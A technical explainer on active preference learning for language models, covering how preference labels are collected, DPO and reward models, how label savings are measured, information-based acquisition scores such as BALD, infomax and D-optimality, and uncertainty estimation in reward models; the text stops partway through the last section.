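# How much labelling does information-based query selection save when collecting preference data for language models?

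## How preference labels are collected and how savings are measured

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Companies that build language models collect these labels late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions, and use them to train it to give answers that people like better. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on comparisons because people pick the better of two answers more easily than they write a good one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

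Labels cost time and money. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per judgement. Trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference-data curation project, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and each pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert puts the cost of a human judgement at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI judgement at less than $0.01.

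Developers usually pick the comparisons to label at random. Since 2023 many researchers have tested an alternative called active preference learning, in which a program gives each candidate comparison an acquisition score before anyone labels it. Annotators then label only the comparisons with the highest scores. If these labels are more informative than labels on random comparisons, a developer can reach the same quality with fewer labels.

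### From two responses to a trained model

To collect a preference label, a developer takes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and samples two responses to it from a language model. The responses differ because the sampling is random. An annotator reads both and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark form a preference pair. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the grades to a binary label before training.

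Many experiments replace human annotators with a judge, meaning a language model or reward model that supplies the labels. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that human labelling would be impractical because their method generates new responses at every step, so no existing labels fit and people would have to be hired for every repetition of every experiment.

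In classic RLHF the labels go into a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into this probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 95% when it scores three points higher. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

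Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

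Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

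In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The log-ratio $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely and negative if it has made $y$ less likely. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

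The formula comes from the same objective as RLHF. For any reward $r$, the language model that best trades off reward against distance from the reference is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward shows that it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. A language model trained this way therefore contains an implicit reward, $\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$. A selection method can compute it for any pair before buying a label.

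### What can be selected

A program choosing which prompts to use might skip a request for the capital of France, because any two responses would be much alike, and keep a request for advice on a difficult letter. A score computed from the prompt alone also saves computation, because the language model has to write responses only for the chosen prompts.

A program can instead take the prompt as given and choose which two responses to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) draw prompts at random, sample 100 candidate responses to each, and let the selection method pick one of the 4,950 possible pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team at Google DeepMind, describes a later system that also takes prompts in random order but picks from 16 candidates, or 120 possible pairs. A program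 can also choose both prompts and pairs. Muldrew and colleagues rank a large batch of prompts, generate responses for the top ones, and then rank each prompt together with its two responses.

Other studies select from a fixed pool of existing preference pairs. Researchers often take a public labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the method picks that pair. These experiments need no new labelling and are repeatable. However, the method can only select comparisons already in the pool, and the responses may come from models quite unlike the one being trained.

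Researchers can also choose which annotator answers each query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats collection as an experimental design problem with a limited budget, in which the value of a query depends on the two responses and on who compares them.

### Offline and online collection

In offline collection, the developer gathers all labels on responses from the initial language model before training. In online collection, training and labelling alternate. Asghari and colleagues, for example, collect labels on a batch of 64 prompts, update the reward model and the language model, and sample the next batch of responses from the updated language model. In an intermediate form, which they call periodic, the developer collects a large block of labels, retrains, and collects the next block with the improved model. Commercial collection tends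 to be periodic because, according to Lambert, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks.

Online collection, which gathers labels on the current model's responses, can save labels even when the pairs are picked at random. As the language model improves, it stops producing many of the responses it wrote at the start, and labels on those old responses are of little use for comparing the ones it produces now. Picking pairs with an acquisition score may add a separate effect.

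Selection from a fixed pool can also run in rounds, with labels from one round guiding which queries are chosen in the next. The responses never change, so a study can choose queries adaptively and still be offline in its responses. A reader therefore has to check both how the queries were chosen and whether new responses were generated during the study.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most selection methods select comparisons whose outcome is uncertain, and the reason for the uncertainty matters. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with two questions that both have the possible answers "head" and "tail". The first is how a tossed coin will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data does not remove it. The second is whether the Swahili word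 *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may find both answers equally likely, but this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking the word up in a dictionary removes it.

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison because annotators disagree or because it has seen too little relevant data. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance that annotators will prefer the first response in each of two comparisons. In one, the responses are equally good birthday poems, and annotators split according to taste. After a thousand more labels, the correct prediction would still be about 50%. In the other, the responses answer a question on tax law, a subject missing from the training data. Nearly every qualified annotator would choose the same answer, and a few labels would move the prediction to 95%. A method that selects comparisons only by how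 close their predictions are to 50% would rank these two equally, and could spend much of its budget on poems. Better-founded acquisition scores are designed to estimate expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that one more label should bring.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's inputs, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out. If a reward model received the annotator's identity along with the text, it could predict some of the disagreement between annotators over poems.

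### The label-saving factor

To measure a saving, researchers run the same training twice, once with the selection method and once with a random baseline, which chooses what to label uniformly at random and keeps everything else equal. They test the model after various numbers of labels. The results form two learning curves, with labels on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one. The label-saving factor is

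$$F(p) = \frac{n_{\text{base}}(p)}{n_{\text{sel}}(p)}$$

where $n_{\text{base}}(p)$ and $n_{\text{sel}}(p)$ are the numbers of labels that the baseline and the selection method need to reach performance $p$. A factor of 2 means that selection halves the labels, and a factor below 1 means that random choice was better.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate the labelling saving. Performance is the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge or annotator prefers the trained model's response to a fixed comparison response. The comparison response often comes from the model before preference training.

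| Labels | Random pairs, offline | Random pairs, online | Selected pairs, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| 4,000 | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| 8,000 | 65% | 67% | 69% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 68% | 70% |

Information-based selection reaches a win rate of 67% with 4,000 labels. Random selection with online collection needs 8,000 labels to reach the same win rate, so the saving is a factor of 2. This factor compares label counts at equal performance. Comparing win rates at 4,000 labels instead shows a lead of three percentage points, which can't be converted into a label saving without knowing how many more labels the baseline would need to catch up.

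Published work often reports how much a selection method improves performance at a fixed labelling budget, but not how much labelling it saves. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed papers on active learning from major AI conferences between 2017 and 2024. Of the 306 that tested a selection method, 169 compared final performance at a fixed budget and only 26 compared the budgets needed to reach a fixed performance. Most plotted learning curves, from which a reader can estimate the saving.

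Where authors do state a saving, they use several forms. If a method needs a fraction $s$ fewer labels, its factor is $1/(1-s)$.

| Form of the result | Calculation | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 33% fewer labels | 1 / 0.67 | about 1.5 |
| 68% fewer labels | 1 / 0.32 | about 3.1 |
| One sixth of the data | 1 / (1/6) | 6 |
| 10% more labels than random | 1 / 1.10 | about 0.9 |

When the percentage of labels saved is high, a small change in it makes a large difference to the label-saving factor. For example, going from 80% to 90% fewer labels doubles the factor from 5 to 10. Kath and colleagues report the inverse of this factor, so their "speed-up factor" of 0.5 is a label-saving factor of 2.

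### Why one experiment can give several factors

The savings factor depends on the performance level at which it is measured. Against random pairs collected offline, the invented selection method has a factor of 1 at a win rate of 54%, 2 at 62% and 4 at 67%. At 69%, the factor is known only to be above 2, because the baseline has not reached that win rate by 16,000 labels. In a fixed pool, the factor must return to 1 once both methods have labelled every pair, because they have then trained on identical data. Kath and colleagues assume that the factor stays roughly constant between those extremes.

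Online learning has no pool to exhaust, and the factor can keep growing. Asghari and colleagues describe win rates with the curve $w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining distance to 100% shrinks. Write $a_0, b_0$ for the baseline and $a_1, b_1$ for the selection method. Setting the two win rates equal gives

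$$F = \frac{a_0}{a_1}\left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

with $n_1$ the labels the selection method has used. If $b_1 = b_0$, the factor is constant. If $b_1$ is one and a half times $b_0$, the factor doubles whenever the number of labels quadruples. A small error in a fitted exponent can thus produce a very large error in a factor projected far beyond the data.

When curves are flat, a small change in win rate can change the savings factor substantially, even without projection. If every offline result in the table were one point higher, the offline baseline would reach 67% at about 12,000 labels instead of 16,000, and the factor would fall from 4 to 3. With 1,000 test prompts and a yes-or-no verdict on each, a win rate near 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone.

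The measured saving depends on the baseline. To reach 67%, the selection method needs a quarter as many labels as offline random pairs and half as many as online random pairs. The factor of 4 against offline pairs combines a factor of 2 from moving online with a factor of 2 from selection, and only the second measures how much choosing informative comparisons saves. Differences in the model or training recipe can also distort the ratio, so Kath and colleagues require both to be identical, along with the dataset. The ratio also depends on which labels are counted. If both methods begin with the same 1,000 random labels and the researcher leaves these out, 16,000 against 4,000 becomes 15,000 against 3,000, and the factor rises from 4 to 5.

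The same pair of training runs can yield different savings factors depending on whether the outcome is reward-model likelihood or benchmark accuracy. Likelihood is the probability that the reward model gives to labels it has not seen, so it depends on the model's confidence. A model that gives the annotator's choice a 55% probability has a log loss of 0.60 on that pair, while one that gives it 95% has a log loss of 0.05. Accuracy counts both as correct. More labels can therefore keep improving likelihood after accuracy has levelled off.

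Win rate is a less direct measure of the reward model because it depends on which responses the language model writes. Scoring a response more accurately does not raise the win rate if the language model would never produce it. Win rate also depends on how the responses are produced. Dwaracherla and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and have the reward model pick the best of several sampled responses, whereas Asghari and colleagues retrain the language model. In both set-ups, the simulator that supplies the training labels also determines the win rate, so the result measures how well the system has learned that simulator's preferences.

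## Scores that approximate the information in a comparison

In principle, a program can calculate a comparison's expected information gain before anyone labels it, because the current reward model predicts how likely each answer is. The program calculates how much each of the two answers would reduce uncertainty, then averages the reductions, weighted by the answers' probabilities. An exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so researchers use scores that take less computation. Some approximate the expected gain, and others are based on a hypothesis about which comparisons make good training data.

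### Expected information gain for one label

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the first response has probability $p$ of winning, the entropy of the label is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, and zero when the outcome is certain.

The reward model's parameters, $\theta$, are uncertain too, because many settings fit the labels collected so far, $\mathcal{D}$. A Bayesian analysis gives each setting a probability, and the entropy $H(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ measures how widely the probability is spread. For a candidate query $q$, made up of a prompt and two responses, the expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the label $y$ arrives:

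$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y)\big]$$

Using this formula directly would mean updating the model for both possible labels of every candidate, or 20,000 times for 10,000 pairs. Each update would also require the entropy of a distribution over a very large number of parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems. The information that a label carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the label, so the same quantity is

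$$\text{EIG}(q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(q)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta(q))\big]$$

where $p_\theta(q)$ is the probability, under parameters $\theta$, that the first response wins. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction and covers all uncertainty about the label. The second is the average entropy of the predictions, which is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed the right parameters. That part is aleatoric, and subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. The gain is large when plausible parameter settings make confident predictions that contradict each other, hence the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

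Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model for which both terms have accurate closed-form approximations. A language model has no such shortcut, because the averages run over every plausible setting of billions of parameters. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, replace the full distribution with an ensemble of $K$ reward models. If member $k$ predicts probability $p_k$, the score is

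$$\text{BALD}(q) = h\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} h(p_k)$$

Training several complete language models would cost too much, so the ensemble members are small networks of a few million parameters each, on top of one frozen language model.

A small ensemble biases the estimate. As *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) points out, the exact formula takes the logarithm of an average, and averaging over a few members gives only a noisy estimate of that average. If the $K$ members are independent draws with similar predictions, the score is too low by a fraction of about $1/K$ on average, or about 25% for four members and 1% for a hundred. This lowers all candidates' scores by roughly the same proportion, so it affects the ranking less than whether the ensemble's disagreement reflects real gaps in the data.

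### A worked example

Suppose four ensemble members predict the probability that annotators will prefer the first response in each of three queries.

| Query | Four predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 bits |

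Query A is like the two equally good birthday poems. All four members predict an even split, so either label would leave their probabilities of being right unchanged. In query B, two members give the first response a 10% chance of winning and two give it a 90% chance. Before the label, each member has a 25% chance of being the right one, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the annotator prefers the first response, the two members that predicted 90% rise to 45% each and the others fall to 5% each. The entropy drops to 1.47 bits, and by symmetry it drops equally after the opposite label. This reduction of 0.53 bits, calculated with the original formula, matches the table, which used the rearranged one. In query C, all four members favour the first response with different degrees of confidence, and one label does little to distinguish them.

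Plain uncertainty sampling, the oldest and simplest of these scores, uses only one prediction $\hat p$ and ranks queries by $h(\hat p)$, so it picks the pairs closest to 50%. If $\hat p$ is the ensemble average, queries A and B both score 1 bit, even though A would teach nothing and B is the most informative of the three. It also ranks A above C. Houlsby and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations of this approach repeatedly queried points where the labels were noisy.

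### Infomax

Infomax ranks response pairs by the variance of the predicted preference across the ensemble:

$$\text{Infomax}(q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Dwaracherla and colleagues use an ensemble of 10 small networks for this, and Asghari and colleagues use 100.

The variance is closely related to the information gain. When the members' predictions are not too far apart, expanding the entropy around the average gives

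$$\text{EIG}(q) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(p_k)}{2\ln 2\;\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

The variance therefore tracks the gain well among pairs with similar average predictions. It understates the gain for pairs with an average close to 0 or 1, where the denominator is small. For example, predictions of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30 have about the same variance as query C but twice the gain, at 0.11 bits. Three members give one outcome a probability of only 0.02, so a label with that outcome would be strong evidence against them.

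Asghari and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." They scored these responses before the ensemble had received any labels, so the variance mainly reflects how differently the language model represents the two texts. As labels arrive, the variance should fall for pairs whose differences the ensemble has learned to score.

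A second score has the same name. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper and a lower bound on each response's score, equal to the ensemble mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It combines these into a best-case and a worst-case probability that one response beats the other, and chooses the pair with the widest gap between the two probabilities. This treats the uncertainties of the two responses as unrelated. Suppose one ensemble member scores the responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 3 and 2. Both predict the same preference probability, so its variance is zero. With bounds one standard deviation from the mean, however, the probability ranges from 27% to 95%, and the pair looks very uncertain.

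BALD and both versions of infomax score one query at a time. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), BALD was meant for choosing a single point and retraining immediately. In batch labelling, the model is not retrained between choices. If it is uncertain about ten pairs for the same reason, all ten score highly, even though labelling the first would remove much of that uncertainty. Melo and colleagues give this redundancy as one reason BALD has performed weakly on preference data.

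### Fisher information in the last layer

Statisticians who design experiments have a way to score a whole batch. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, where the calculation is simple. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features $\Phi(x,y)$, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let $z_i = \Phi(x_i,y_{i,1}) - \Phi(x_i,y_{i,2})$ be the difference in features between the two responses in pair $i$, and $\hat p_i$ the predicted preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information that a batch $\mathcal{C}$ carries about the last-layer weights is the matrix

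$$\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

A pair of responses adds most to the information matrix when their features differ strongly and the outcome of the comparison is hard to predict. D-optimality chooses the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence region around the estimated weights, and it uses the same criterion to choose both the conversation and the annotator.

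The determinant increases less when comparisons are redundant. Suppose there are two features and the starting matrix is the identity, whose determinant is 1. Two comparisons that each add 3 in the same direction raise the determinant to 7, while two that add 3 in perpendicular directions raise it to 16. Checking every possible batch would take too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate the search. They give each candidate a weight, start with all candidates included, and keep those whose removal would reduce the determinant fastest.

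D-optimality approximates the same quantity as BALD by a different route. With enough data, the uncertainty about the last-layer weights is roughly Gaussian, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, which is the inverse of the Fisher information. If the program also counts the information from labels it already has, the gain from adding a single pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(1 + \hat p(1-\hat p)\,V\big), \qquad V = z^\top \mathcal{I}_{\text{past}}^{-1} z$$

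where $V$ is the variance of the estimated score difference. For small $V$ this agrees with the approximation to BALD above. The method needs no ensemble, but it treats the features as fixed and so leaves out any uncertainty in the earlier layers. Shen and colleagues suggest that it works because the language model's features are already close to what a linear reward needs.

### Two scores used with DPO

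DPO has no separate reward model or ensemble, so Muldrew and colleagues looked for scores that a program can compute from the language model alone. One is the predictive entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt, which they estimate from $N$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

The entropy of the model's responses to a prompt is high when the model could write many different responses and low when it nearly always writes the same one. It measures uncertainty about what the model will write and doesn't directly measure uncertainty about which response people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the model has fully learned readers' tastes. Longer responses also tend to raise the score, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (word fragments). A 200-token answer with 1 bit of uncertainty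 per token scores 200 bits, ten times as much as a 10-token answer with 2 bits per token. Muldrew and colleagues use entropy because they expect the model's implicit preferences to be wrong more often on high-entropy prompts, which is a hypothesis about where errors occur rather than an estimate of information gain.

Their other score is the implicit reward margin, the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards:

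$$\text{Margin}(q) = \big|\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_1) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

The program selects the pairs with the largest margins, for which the model's predicted preference is closest to 0 or 1. Uncertainty sampling would rank the same pairs in the opposite order. Muldrew and colleagues justify the choice with the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r = \beta\,\ell_\theta$ is the implicit reward. If the model strongly favours the wrong response, the weight is close to 1 and the label causes a large correction. They expect such errors to be common early in training.

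The argument depends on how often the model is wrong. At a margin of 3, the model gives its favoured response a 95% chance. The pair's weight in the gradient is then 0.95 if the annotator disagrees with the model and 0.05 if the annotator agrees, whereas a pair with zero margin has a weight of 0.5 either way. The average weight of the high-margin pairs therefore exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of them. Such pairs could still produce larger updates, because the gradient also depends on how much the two responses differ. In the first round, the score can't rank pairs because the language model is identical to the reference model and every margin is zero.

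Muldrew and colleagues also combine the two scores, filtering prompts by entropy and then ranking pairs by margin. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-stage version. *CoAct* (2026) describes the margin score as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, the opposite of the original definition. Results for "preference certainty" in different papers may therefore come from opposite selection rules. Selection for DPO does not have to use either score. ActiveDPO uses gradients of the implicit reward instead, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026).

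The table below applies the scores to queries A, B and C. For D-optimality, $V$ is the variance of the score differences implied by the four predictions. The margin is calculated for a single model that predicts the average of the four. The table omits predictive entropy because it depends on the prompt and the language model and can't be computed from these predictions.

| Score | A | B | C | First choice | Relation to information gain |
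|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 0 | 0.53 | 0.05 | B | Estimates it from an ensemble |
| Infomax | 0 | 0.21 | 0.02 | B | Approximates it for similar average predictions |
| D-optimality, one pair | 0 | 0.57 | 0.05 | B | Approximates it for the last layer |
| Uncertainty sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | A or B | Heuristic; includes label noise |
| Implicit reward margin | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | C | Heuristic; favours confident predictions |

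The margin score picks C, which has a tenth of the information gain of B. C is not necessarily the worse training example, because a large margin may indicate a large difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues propose two methods designed to find such differences, DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling.

### Learning the reward and finding the best response

A perfect estimate of information gain could still select the wrong comparisons, because it counts all information about the reward equally. Consider four candidate responses to one prompt, with these scores from four ensemble members:

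| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Every member ranks responses 1 and 2 above responses 3 and 4. The members disagree most about whether 3 or 4 is worse, so BALD and infomax both select that pair for comparison. The label would provide 0.87 bits, against 0.16 bits for comparing 1 with 2. But comparing 3 with 4 would leave the members evenly split over which response is best. If the system will only ever show users its best response, the useful comparison is 1 with 2, even though it provides less information.

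Double Thompson sampling is designed for this goal. The program draws an ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats the process to get a second response. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second draw, up to 30 times in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, and picks the second response at random if they still match. In the example, every draw yields response 1 or 2, so the program compares those two and almost never uses a label on the others. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that infomax did very well early in training but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that infomax may have used labels to gain information that didn't help to find good responses.

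The method comes from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a program learns which option is best by repeatedly comparing two of them. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that the original algorithm, by Wu and Liu (2016), also excludes options that are unlikely to win. The version for language models relies on the random draws alone. Neither version calculates how much information a label would provide. When two excellent responses are nearly tied, small differences between members can lead the program to compare them repeatedly, although the label is nearly random and the choice between them hardly matters.

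*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different remedy. It still uses expected information gain, but measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about predictions on the inputs that matter, instead of uncertainty about the parameters. The paper gives an example in which BALD's score grows without limit while the information about the relevant predictions shrinks to zero. In its classification experiments, models trained on BALD's selections became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure inputs for BALD to select. A pool of prompts collected from the web could have the same problem.

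Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the winner of every pair rather than only find the best response. A reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two wrongly, which matters in reinforcement learning because it scores whatever the language model writes, including many mediocre responses. Zhao and Jun criticise D-optimality for reducing uncertainty about reward differences even when the winner is already clear. They score each pair by the half-width of the confidence interval around its reward difference, minus the size of the estimated difference. A pair with an estimated difference of 5 ± 3 scores −2, and its winner is clear because the whole interval lies above zero. A pair at 0.5 ± 1 scores 0.5, so it goes to the annotator first.

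They prove that the saving can be large in an artificial case with $d$ unrelated comparisons, where all but one have a clear winner and the other has a small score difference $\epsilon$. Choosing by the width of the interval takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while choosing by their score takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage should be smaller for real comparisons, because they share features and a label on one pair also helps to predict others.

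The best score also depends on whether the language model changes during collection. In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the model was fixed and kept producing poor responses, which infomax could select for labelling. A model that improves during collection, like that of Asghari and colleagues, gives infomax fewer poor responses to select.

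## Whether reward models know what they do not know

BALD, infomax and D-optimality all depend on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A standard reward model does not provide one, because it gives each response a single score with no indication of how well the data support it. Researchers therefore build models that produce a range of plausible scores, and check whether the range is wide for the comparisons that the model gets most wrong.

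### Ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned all the layers on preference pairs. They also varied the data between copies by counting each pair either twice or not at all, with equal probability.

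Full copies are expensive. Ten reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, take up about 90 GB, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). Most later studies keep one language model and train several small output networks, called heads, on the features it computes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, trains an ensemble of $K$ heads by minimising

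$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}}\rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_k(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r_k(x_i,y_{i,l})\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $\theta_k$ are the $d$ parameters of head $k$, and $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. The $\lambda$ term pulls each head towards its own random starting point $\theta_k^{\text{init}}$. Where labels are plentiful they overpower this pull and the heads agree, and where labels are scarce the heads keep their different starting opinions. Dwaracherla and colleagues and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) use the same device. The $\gamma$ term keeps scores centred on zero. Without it, the heads' scores could differ by constants that cancel in every comparison, and their spread would suggest uncertainty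 where there is none.

An epistemic neural network is a network with an extra random input, called an index, whose effect on the output represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a simple case in which the index is the number of the member. Asghari and colleagues build each of their 100 members from two small networks:

$$r_k(x,y) = g_k\big(\Phi(x,y)\big) + h_k\big(\Phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x,y)$ are the language model's features for a prompt and response. The prior network $h_k$ has random weights that never change, and training adjusts only $g_k$. Suppose one prior network scores the first response in a pair 2 points higher than the second, another scores it 2 points lower, and the trained networks initially add nothing to either difference. The two members then predict that an annotator will choose the first response with probability 88% and 12%. If labels on similar pairs show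 that annotators choose the first response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 point, training shifts the trained networks' contributions to −1 and +3, and both members predict 73%. These corrections don't apply to an unfamiliar pair, so the members still disagree there. Together, the 200 small networks add well under 5% to the parameter count of a nine-billion-parameter reward model.

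*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) replaces the separate members of an ensemble with a single small network, the epinet. The epinet takes the features and a random vector as inputs and contains a fixed prior network. Each new random vector gives another plausible prediction, and this takes less computation than an ensemble.

The Laplace approximation needs no members at all. It starts from the best-fitting weights of a linear last layer and treats the uncertainty around them as Gaussian, with a covariance matrix $H^{-1}$ given by the curvature of the loss:

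$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\Phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\,\Phi(x,y)}$$

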